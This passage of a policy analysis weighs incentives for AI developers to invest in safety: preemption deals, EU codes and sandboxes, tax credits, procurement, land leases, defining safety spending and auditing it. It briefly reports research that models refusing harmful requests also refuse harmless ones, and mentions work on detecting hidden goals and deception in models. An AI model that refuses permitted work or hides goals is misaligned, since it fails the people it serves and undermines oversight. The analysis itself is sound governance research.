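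In exchange, large developers would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires. The auditors would have had full access to company records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million in New York and Illinois. The audits and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

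The draft would have imposed these duties on every large developer. It was therefore a bargain between Congress and the industry as a whole, and a company that performed badly would have paid a fine but remained exempt from state law. Congress could instead make preemption an exchange with each developer by displacing state law only for those that pass their audits. It could then withdraw the exemption from a single company.

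Opponents objected to what the public would lose during the freeze. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that companies would use the freeze in court to get other state measures struck down. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind the bill the White House opposed, told a December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), answered that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. The burden on small businesses is a weak argument for displacing the frontier laws, which already reserve their fullest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

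Nobody has published a good estimate of what preemption is worth to a developer. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA's chief economist put the benefit to the federal government at about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, based on his association's own assumptions. Existing state laws cost a frontier developer little, so most of the value of preemption comes from blocking future ones. If the invented developer sees a 30% chance of a state law that would cost it $400 million a year, preventing that law is worth $120 million a year. A developer that expects no such law would pay almost nothing for preemption.

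Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's redraft would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. They also report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

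Changing the ceiling to a floor removes nearly all the relief. A developer that meets the federal standard would escape only state laws that require less, which it would mostly satisfy anyway. The $400 million state law in the example would still apply. Trahan's new version protects the public better, but it gives Congress much less to trade.

Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September over stronger duties for AI developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand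 proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks. A duty to prevent catastrophic risks could force a developer to spend far more than an audit of its own published framework would.

The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November, Cruz said he hoped the two parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed in both chambers to override a veto.

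The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September that includes internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If they keep that promise, a law that offers preemption in exchange for audits would partly secure what the companies have already volunteered, though it would also add penalties and a licensed auditor.

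### Lighter supervision

The European Union rewards AI developers for cooperating without waiving any of their duties. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, while one that refuses must show this another way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission says it will supervise signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the code, and the Act requires it to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

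OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign that chapter commit to giving the people who manage severe risks adequate staff, money and computing power, but the chapter doesn't specify an amount. The hypothetical developer might therefore meet this commitment by spending $300 million a year.

The Commission can easily withdraw this leniency by stepping up inspections of a signatory that breaks its commitments. The public also loses little, because every legal duty remains in force. But the leniency is worth little to a developer that expects to obey the law. Suppose the invented developer could be fined $500 million, and that signing cuts its yearly chance of that fine from 2% to 1%. Signing would save it an average of $5 million a year, plus some paperwork. A company with more turnover, or more doubt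 about whether it complies, would gain more.

The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes give firmer protection. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. If the company follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act. It must still compensate anyone it injures, and the regulator can suspend the tests if they reveal serious risks that the company can't reduce.

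An amnesty that lasts as long as a test makes sense for a start-up that is unsure how the law applies to its product, but it suits a frontier developer less well. National authorities supervise most sandboxes, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so a place in a national sandbox might not protect the developer's main model. American states could copy the arrangement, but they would be waiving fines of at most a few million dollars.

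### Tax credits for safety

Public support uses public money or resources but leaves existing legal protections in place. *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, centres on a tax credit for AI safety research. They argue that companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making AI powerful than on making it safe, and that a credit can make safety research profitable without penalising other research. Their precedent is the American tax credit for research on rare-disease drugs. The proposed credit would change how a research director assigns the next team or cluster of chips, even at a company with plenty of money.

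Congress would have to pass the credit, and which spending should qualify is a hard problem of its own. The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% credit, available only to companies that spend more than they did the year before, publish their findings and maintain a public safety policy. The credit would expire after ten years. For the invented developer, a 25% rate could lead to very different payments:

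| What the 25% credit covers | First year at $800 million | Each later year at $800 million | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety spending | $200 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Spending above a fixed $300 million | $125 million | $125 million | $625 million |
| Spending above the previous year's | $125 million | Nothing | $125 million |

The credit on all spending wastes $75 million a year on work the developer was already doing. The credit on growth avoids that waste, but a developer that raises its safety spending once and keeps it there gets a single payment of $125 million for $2.5 billion of extra work, so it might spread the increase over several years to collect more. A fixed baseline avoids both problems but still covers only a quarter of the extra cost, so the government would need to add another offer or set a much higher rate.

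The same credit can be worth very different amounts to two developers. A company with no taxable profit gets no immediate benefit unless the government pays the credit in cash. How the credit treats computing costs could matter even more. The existing research credit covers some payments for rented computers, but Treasury rules may exclude a company that reserves capacity for its exclusive use in someone else's data centre, which Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* criticizes. A safety credit that copied those rules could leave out one of the largest costs of safety testing.

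A safety credit also has to offer more than developers already get. Congress's Joint Economic Committee lists the immediate deduction of domestic research costs as a now-permanent tax break. Neither that deduction nor the existing research credit favours safety, so only an additional benefit would encourage developers to shift spending towards it.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also propose a credit for customers. Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a 10% tax credit for businesses and individuals who buy AI services with a safety certificate. Foreign developers would have to earn the certificate too if they wanted American customers to get the discount, just as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to meet American energy standards. No other offer considered here gives a government this much influence over developers abroad.

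However, this is an expensive way to buy safety investment. Every $10 billion of certified sales would cost the Treasury $1 billion. If the hypothetical developer made half of those sales, its customers would collect $500 million a year, as much as all the extra safety work would cost. The developer would receive only the part it could recover through higher prices or extra sales. The reward also grows with sales, so the largest company gains most even if a smaller rival has done more for safety.

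The third part of the plan would take back tax benefits from developers whose systems later cause significant safety failures. Narotzki, who reviewed a 2025 draft of the article, describes this recapture alongside tax surcharges for preventable risks, with the revenue going to independent safety research. Recapture is a form of clawback, a provision that lets the government recover a benefit when a firm fails to deliver. Here harm triggers the repayment, so a developer could spend every dollar it promised and still have to repay.

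Recapture is most useful after a moderate failure. If the invented developer had received $625 million over five years, the threat of repaying it would give the company a real incentive to prevent an accident that cost other people $1 billion. After a $100 billion accident, the company would already be bankrupt, and the government would have to claim repayment alongside its other creditors. The threat also gives a developer a reason to hide failures that nobody else has noticed. The surcharges face similar measurement problems, and Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that AI taxes must match the specific harms they aim to reduce.

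### Contracts and land

Under Arbel's proposed "AI Safety Charter", companies that show leadership in safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. He also proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, provided they publish some of their safety practices or tools. Agencies could start on much of this without a new tax law, although a formal purchasing preference would have to fit existing contract rules.

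The charter would be worth a lot to companies that sell to the government and almost nothing to others. If the invented developer keeps 20 cents of each dollar of federal sales as profit, it would need about $2.3 billion a year in extra contracts to earn $465 million. The government can withdraw the preference when it awards the next contract, so this is one of the easier offers to take back. But agencies might have to accept a worse or more expensive product, and a president could use a vague standard of "leadership" to favour friendly companies.

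The government once went further and attached security conditions to leases of federal land. President Biden's executive order of January 14, 2025 told the defence and energy departments each to find at least three federal sites that companies could lease for large AI data centres. The companies would pay for construction and supply enough clean power for the sites. They would also have to meet strict security standards for their facilities and models, and work with the government to assess the national security risks of models they developed there.

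Opening a data centre months earlier could be worth far more than the land itself to a developer short of electricity and permits, but a developer with enough computing power would gain little. The government also loses leverage over the tenant as the project advances. It can refuse the lease before construction, but afterwards it would have to evict a company from a multibillion-dollar building, which both sides know is unlikely.

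President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, six months after President Biden signed it. The order that replaced it also opened federal land to large data centres, but did not require tenants to work with the government on testing their models. Companies could then get much the same benefit without the condition, so they no longer had a reason to accept it.

### Do incentives have little downside?

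Arbel claims that incentives such as tax credits, purchasing preferences and prizes have positive expected value "with little downside". He describes them as cheap, politically feasible and compatible with every other approach to regulation. They have an obvious advantage over a liability shield, since nobody loses a right to sue. But they could do harm in at least three ways.

Support for one developer can make the race between developers more dangerous. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen (2023) models competitors who divide their spending between safety and performance, and a government that lowers the price of computing for one of them. This subsidy often improves safety when the favoured developer is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but can often reduce it when that developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious. A plausible explanation is that the subsidy makes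 the favoured developer a stronger competitor, and its rivals neglect safety to keep up.

This result applies most directly to land and computing power, which a developer can use to train more capable models. It applies less to a credit that pays only for additional safety work. Purchasing preferences fall in between, because a developer can spend the extra revenue on either. An official who wants to subsidise the safer company would also need to know how much safer it is, and a well-presented safety policy is poor evidence of that.

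The second danger is relabelling, which means reporting existing or unrelated spending as safety spending to earn the reward. If the invented developer reclassified $100 million of routine product testing as safety research, a 25% credit would pay it $25 million for no additional safety work. The public would lose the money and might also believe that safety spending had risen. Arbel replies that developers already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational. But relabelling doesn't require an elaborate scheme or divert any research.

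Finally, incentives can weaken the case for a law. Arbel expects the opposite, because subsidised research would produce better tests and practices that later rules could adopt. That may well happen, but a Congress that has just passed a safety credit can also tell voters that it has dealt with the problem. For the $700 million law in the earlier example, each five-point fall in the chance of passing reduces the public's safety by five units on average. Arbel also hopes that subsidised best practice will become the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases, but if the first certificates are weak, courts could adopt a weak standard.

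Arbel's claim is fairly convincing for a research credit with a fixed baseline, an outside audit and an expiry date, because the likely loss is wasted money, which Congress can limit. The claim is much less convincing for the customer credit, which could cost billions, or for land and computing power, which could speed up the work that creates the risk. The table assumes that Congress or the president attaches a safety condition to the American offers, but several of the actual proposals did not include one.

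| Offer | How it works | Who can grant it | Who gains most | Can the government withdraw it? | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability shield | Blocks some lawsuits against a developer that meets safety conditions | Congress or a state legislature | Companies with large assets and many risky uses | Yes, if the law allows revocation | Compensation and the deterrent effect of lawsuits |
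| Preemption | Replaces state rules with a federal one | Congress | Companies that expect strict state laws | Hard to do for one company; can expire for all | State protections and the chance to respond to new risks |
| EU code of practice | Simplifies proof of compliance and focuses supervision | European Commission | Companies with high EU turnover or uncertain compliance | Yes, quickly | Some independent scrutiny |
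| EU sandbox | Rules out fines during supervised tests | Authorities running the sandbox | Companies testing new products | Yes, by suspending the tests | Fines for breaches made in good faith |
| Research credit | Cuts tax in proportion to safety spending | Congress | Profitable companies with costs that qualify | Yes, through tax audits, recapture or expiry | Tax revenue |
| Customer credit | Makes certified AI services cheaper | Congress | Companies with the highest certified sales | Yes, by cancelling the certificate | Potentially far more tax revenue |
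| Purchasing preference | Favours safer developers for federal contracts | Federal agencies, within contract law | Companies that sell to the government | Yes, at the next contract | Value for money and some competition |
| Federal land | Leases sites for data centres on security conditions | President and agencies, within existing law | Companies short of power and permits | Easily before construction, rarely afterwards | Use of the land, and time if AI development speeds up |

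## Defining what counts as safety investment

A tax credit or a liability shield can reward safety investment only if its terms define what counts as safety investment. The definition can be based on the money, people, or compute a developer uses for safety work, or on the results it achieves, such as passing a test or meeting a security standard.

| What the deal counts | What it measures | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
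|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The cost of the work | Whether the work is any good | Moving other costs under the safety heading |
| Staff | How many people work on safety | Their skill, and whether they have enough compute | Giving product engineers safety titles |
| Compute | Access to the chips that safety teams and model training compete for | Work that needs few chips, such as physical security | Counting ordinary training as safety research |
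| Results | Performance on a test or against a standard | Risks for which no test exists | Training the model for the test, or simply making it more capable |

A developer can safely promise money, staff or compute because it controls them, whereas it can't guarantee that its researchers will solve a problem. But it could deliver all the promised resources without making anyone safer.

### Money and relabelling

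Money is the simplest unit for measuring safety investment, since developers already keep accounts. But a developer that owns its chips chooses what to charge its own safety team for them. If the team uses 100 million chip-hours a year and the developer raises the internal price from $2 to $3, reported safety spending rises by $100 million with no change in the safety work. A deal that measures investment in money should therefore fix the price of compute in advance.

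Relabelling is a bigger problem, and a Chinese tax cut provides good evidence of its size. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies InnoCom, a programme that lowers a qualifying company's income tax rate to 15%. The standard rate was 33% for domestic companies before a 2008 reform and 25% afterwards. To qualify, a company must spend a minimum share of its sales on research, pass a special audit and meet some looser conditions, such as employing enough graduates. The minimum was 5% for all companies until the reform changed it to 6% for small companies, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. Because the lower rate applies to all of a qualifying company's profits, a company just short of its minimum misses out on the entire tax cut.

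In tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year, companies clustered as expected at the minimum for their own size, which was 6% for small companies, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. They did not cluster at the minimums for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies, which had other tax breaks until 2008, began to cluster only after losing them. Chen and colleagues estimated how much research companies near the thresholds would have reported without the programme. By their estimate, the programme had by 2011 raised reported research by about 25% among large companies, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

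Part of that increase was other spending relabelled as research. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries and business travel. At each threshold, companies' other administrative expenses suddenly dropped. For large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues modelled how companies choose between doing research and relabelling other costs. They estimated that companies relabelled 24.2% of reported research spending on average, from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of companies to 42.3% at the ninetieth.

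The 24.2% is a share of all reported research, so the relabelled share of the increase must be higher. At that rate, a company that reports 100 units of research has about 24 relabelled units and 76 real ones. If its real research grew by 16.4%, the median increase in the model, it would have done about 65 units without the tax cut. Its reported research therefore rose by about 35 units, and roughly two-thirds of that rise was relabelling. This is only a rough guide because it combines an average with a median.

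Some of the drop in administrative expenses may also have been real, if companies moved resources into research or started recording research more accurately. Chen and colleagues reran the model assuming that a quarter of the drop was real, and their other estimates hardly changed.

The companies relabelled spending where their accounts made it easy. Chen and colleagues found no sign that the companies understated their sales, and tax officials held invoices that made it hard to invent purchases. A frontier developer has far more room to relabel because it spends much more on similar work by similar people than it does on safety. The hypothetical developer spends $9.7 billion a year on other research and development, so it could produce the whole $500 million increase by relabelling about 5% of that.

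Chen and colleagues also found that a threshold can work better than a proportional tax credit when relabelling is common, because officials can concentrate their checks on fewer companies. There are few enough frontier developers for officials to check them all, so that advantage matters less here.

### What the US research credit would let through

Congress could borrow a definition from the existing research tax credit, which pays 20% of qualifying research expenses above a base amount. The State of Indiana's *Internal Use Software* summarises the eligibility rules as a four-part test. The work must aim at a new or improved product or process, rely on science or engineering, try to resolve a technical uncertainty, and involve experimentation. Federal regulations require the experiments to concern function, performance, reliability or quality.

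This test screens out routine work but not capability research, so if Congress simply raised the credit's rate, developers would get most of the extra money for making their models more powerful.

The credit also excludes some work that a safety deal should count. It covers only research done in the United States, and PolicyRisk's summary of the law lists routine quality testing and research after commercial production among the exclusions. IRS guidance also disallows ordinary quality-control testing. A developer might therefore get the credit for inventing a new test for dangerous capabilities but not for running it before every release. Software that a company builds mainly for its own use generally doesn't qualify either, though the Federal Register (2016) describes an exception for software used in qualifying research. That exception could cover a tool for studying how models deceive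 people but might not cover one for monitoring who can copy a model.

### Staff

Officials can check a staff count fairly easily, because each employee has a contract and a manager. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a short forum post, suggests letting a company deduct an extra 50% of each safety researcher's salary. A developer could inflate its count by renaming other jobs as safety research. It could also hire safety researchers away from universities and rivals, which would raise its own count without adding anyone to the field. And researchers who can't get enough compute may achieve little, as happened at OpenAI.

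### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. If it had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 units by 2027, the pledge would still be for 20 units, or 2% of the later total. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". Readers could easily have taken that to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have.

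OpenAI also did not define what would count towards the 20%. It called the Superalignment team its main bet on basic research, but expected many other teams to contribute. It gave no rule for deciding how much of those teams' compute was for superintelligence rather than products.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never received close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which draws on interviews with six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused this team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of the six said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya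 Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which by that point had about 25 members.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it worsened after Sutskever and other directors tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

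Arbel writes that OpenAI left the team with only 1% to 2% of its compute. Kahn mentions those percentages only as an example of how OpenAI might have interpreted its promise. One of his sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little compute in 2023 and 2024 and still claimed to be on schedule.

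A deal that counts compute can avoid these problems with more precise terms. The hypothetical developer could promise safety research 8% of the compute it uses for research and development each quarter. If it instead promised a fixed amount equal to 8% of its compute at signing, the safety share would fall to 1% after three years if its capacity doubled every year. The deal would also need a way to compare old chips with new ones, and a rule that lets safety researchers use their share without asking the managers who run product development.

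### Why safety work often makes models more useful

Customers will pay for some safety features, such as AI systems that follow instructions reliably, admit when they don't know something, and ignore malicious text on a web page. Methods for supervising very advanced models can also produce better training data, which makes the next model more capable.

Arbel says the most serious objection to subsidising safety research is that safety work is hard to separate from capability work. Rewarding work that would pay for itself commercially produces little extra safety investment. But a definition that excluded everything commercially useful would exclude some of the best safety work, because developers are most likely to adopt methods that also improve their products.

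The overlap makes test results especially hard to interpret. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, measure anything beyond general capability. The researchers ranked models by a single score combining 12 capability benchmarks, then compared that ranking with the models' ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to rank lower on safety. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from a capability test.

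| What the benchmark tests | Example | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of advanced models | QuALITY | 89% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | TAP | −43% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

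About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer could raise its score on the first three in the table just by training a larger model and then present that as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. But ordinary progress makes the score on the weapons benchmark worse, so a developer whose score holds steady as its models improve has probably done something to prevent the decline. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

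Those results came from models available in 2024, and later research has complicated them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks for the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability benchmarks was strongly negative. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

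In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. The BBQ score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

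Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A deal that rewards refusals should therefore also limit needless ones, or a developer could pass with a model that refuses almost everything.

Newer benchmarks don't show a consistent relationship between safety and capability. More capable models generally behaved more safely when operating a computer in *LPS-Bench* (2026), but *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and avoiding dangerous behaviour. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Before using a benchmark in a deal, an official should check how its scores relate to capability in current models.

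The scoring formula also matters. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score rewards models for catching unsafe records and raising few false alarms, but gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested. A formula that weights safe and unsafe records equally would give that program 0.5, the same as random guessing.

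Wang and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks for agents rank the same models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, came first of 18 on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, possibly because it isn't very good at carrying out tasks in general. It came last at recognising safe records on R-Judge. If a deal required only "a recognised safety test", a developer could pick whichever test suited its model.

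Security standards have less of this problem because, as Ren and colleagues note, improvements in a computer system's security are easier to distinguish from improvements in its performance. A developer could still game a standard by certifying one well-protected data centre while keeping copies of its model in another.

### Sorting the hard cases

A workable definition would count work whose main purpose is to reduce a serious harm named in the deal, if the developer would have little commercial or legal reason to do it without the regulatory relief. When work serves both safety and sales, only the extra cost of the safety part would count. The developer would also have to keep records that an auditor could check.

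**Training from human feedback** mostly fails this test. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI treated this method as one of the three pillars of its alignment research, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But it also makes a chatbot pleasant to use, and scores on the benchmarks for it correlate closely with capability. The deal should count only the cost of feedback aimed at a named harm, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. If the invented developer's reported $800 million of safety spending included $250 million for human feedback, of which only $30 million was for named harms, its total would fall to $580 million.

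**Misuse classifiers** are separate models that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse, such as an attempt to build a weapon. They should count as safety investment when they target a named harm, but not when they filter spam or protect the company's image. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were not better at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards, so this protection probably needs its own investment. A developer could double its spending on running classifiers by doubling its sales, so the deal should count development costs in full but cap the credit for running costs.

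**Interpretability** research studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It should count if it aims to detect dangers such as hidden goals, but not if it aims to make training cheaper. Ren and colleagues left this field out of their analysis because it had no well-established benchmarks. Without benchmarks, a deal would have to measure staff and compute instead of results. Requiring the developer to publish its findings would let outsiders judge the work.

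**Securing model weights** means protecting the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Developers already have a strong commercial reason to protect the weights, so ordinary security shouldn't count. The deal should count only the additional cost of meeting a higher standard, such as one designed to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

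**Pre-release testing** for dangerous capabilities or ways around the safeguards should count, but testing for ordinary bugs should not. Since the EU already requires developers of the most capable models to test them, the deal should count only testing beyond what the law requires. It should include routine repeats of these tests, which the research credit may exclude, because each new model could have new dangers.

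**Compute used by AI systems that do safety research** is the hardest case, and it could become the largest. In 2023, OpenAI set out to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then give it vast amounts of compute to work on alignment. Building such a system is capability work, because it could also help design more powerful models. The deal should exclude the cost of training it and count only the compute it uses on safety projects that people have approved. Even then, thousands of AI agents could use up $100 million of compute without finding anything useful, so there should be a separate limit on how much of this compute counts until outsiders have reviewed some of the results.

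### Which definition suits which purpose

A tax credit has to be based on spending, because tax officials work from a company's accounts. It needs the narrowest list of qualifying work and a fixed price for internal compute, since every dollar relabelled as safety spending costs the Treasury money.

If the government's main worry is that safety teams lose out to product teams, it should count compute, measured every quarter as a share of current use. Staff numbers are more useful for a programme meant to train new researchers, provided the developer gets credit only for people new to the field.

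A liability shield should depend on results, because people injured by a model lose their right to sue however much its developer spent on safety. The most suitable results are meeting security standards and passing tests whose scores don't improve with ordinary capability gains. For problems that nobody knows how to solve or test, the government can only reward the effort and ask to see the findings.

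The invented developer's deal could combine these measures by requiring $800 million of spending under the narrow definition, at least 8% of research compute for safety in every quarter, and a security standard for the weights. The developer could then meet its target by relabelling product work or overcharging its safety team for chips only if it also deceived whoever checks its compute records and security.

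## Verifying the investment

An auditor has to check whether the hypothetical developer meets its targets for spending, compute and security. The developer holds nearly all the evidence and gets regulatory relief if it passes. Financial auditors face the same difficulty with company accounts, and many of their methods apply here.

### The procedure

Verification starts before anyone signs, when the auditor sets a baseline. The auditor takes the developer's records for the two or three years before talks began and recalculates safety spending under the deal's definition. The developer's $300 million might include $80 million of general training from human feedback, which the deal doesn't count. The baseline would then be $220 million, and reaching the target would take another $580 million. Both sides need to know this before they agree on terms.

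If the government rewards the increase in safety spending, the developer also has a reason to understate what it spent before. It could leave $100 million of existing safety work out of the historical figure, report it in the first year of the deal, and collect a fifth of the reward without doing anything new. Basing the historical figure on years before the talks makes it harder for the developer to lower it by postponing projects.

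The auditor then needs company-wide access to accounts, staff, and the logs of the software that assigns computing jobs to chips. Chen and colleagues, for instance, detected relabelling by looking at companies' other expenses. An auditor who saw only the $800 million safety budget could not notice that product testing had shrunk by $100 million in the same year.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
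|---|---|---|
| Accounts and invoices | That money went to a named supplier or employee | What the work was for, or whether it was any good |
| Compute logs | How many chips a team used, and when | Whether the job matched its label |
| Payroll and interviews | Who worked on safety, and whether they got the resources they asked for | The company's total spending |
| Code, papers and test results | That the work exists | What it cost, or whether the company would have done it anyway |
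| Tests the auditor reruns | Whether reported results hold up | Risks that the tests do not cover |

Adding up the compute logs is a good way to catch false entries. Suppose the invented developer has 150,000 chips for research. In a quarter of 2,190 hours, they can supply at most about 329 million chip-hours. Safety research should get 8% of that, or about 26 million. If all the teams' logs add up to 380 million, someone has counted some hours twice. The auditor can check the number of chips against purchase invoices, data-centre leases and electricity bills, which come from other companies. But to find out what a job was for, the auditor has to open it and read the code.

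Interviews are an easy way to find out if a team is not getting what the company promised it. At OpenAI, an auditor with a list of the Superalignment team's refused requests for chips could have spotted the shortfall within months. The auditor should choose whom to interview, talk to them without a manager present and keep their names out of the report.

The auditor can't read every project, so it draws a random sample. Financial auditors often pick dollars at random and examine the item each dollar belongs to, because picking projects at random would give a $50,000 study the same weight as a $50 million one. If the developer has relabelled $100 million of the $800 million, a random sample of 30 dollars has a 98% chance of including at least one of the relabelled dollars. If the auditor recognises a relabelled project only half the time, the chance of catching one falls to about 86%.

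Estimating how much the developer overstated its investment takes a much larger sample. If 4 of 40 sampled dollars fail, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 24%, or $22 million to $190 million. If 40 of 400 fail, the range narrows to about $58 million to $107 million. The deal should specify in advance which figure in the range determines the reward.

For each sampled project, the auditor checks whether anybody did the work and whether the company used it. A misuse classifier should be running on the live product, and the records of a pre-release test should predate the release. Research is harder to judge because a well-run study may find nothing useful, and a deal shouldn't punish a company for that. But if $300 million of research has not contributed to any safeguard, release decision or later study after two years, the auditor should ask why.

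The auditor's report should give the amount accepted, the amount rejected with reasons, and a list of anything the auditor asked for and didn't get. A different team then repeats a randomly chosen part of the audit without warning, in case the auditor was careless or too friendly with the developer.

### Protecting trade secrets

A developer may object that compute logs reveal how it trains its models. The auditor can largely address this objection by reading the records on the developer's own computers and publishing only the conclusions. For example, the auditor could report that safety research got 8.3% of research compute without giving the total.

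The developer may also want to redact parts of the report, and could use redactions to hide a bad finding. Anthropic agreed to terms for redactions in October 2026, when it let six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, work inside the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't disclose the redacted information. The categories include customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

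California's law on AI auditors, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), has a similar rule for the annual reports that state-designated auditors must file. The auditors may remove trade secrets, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A safety deal could also let a government official read the full version, so that the developer and its auditor are not the only ones who know what was removed.

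### Who should choose and pay the auditor

A company that needs an audit usually hires its own auditor, and can hire a different one next time if it dislikes the result. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each factory in the study chose and paid a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure emissions.

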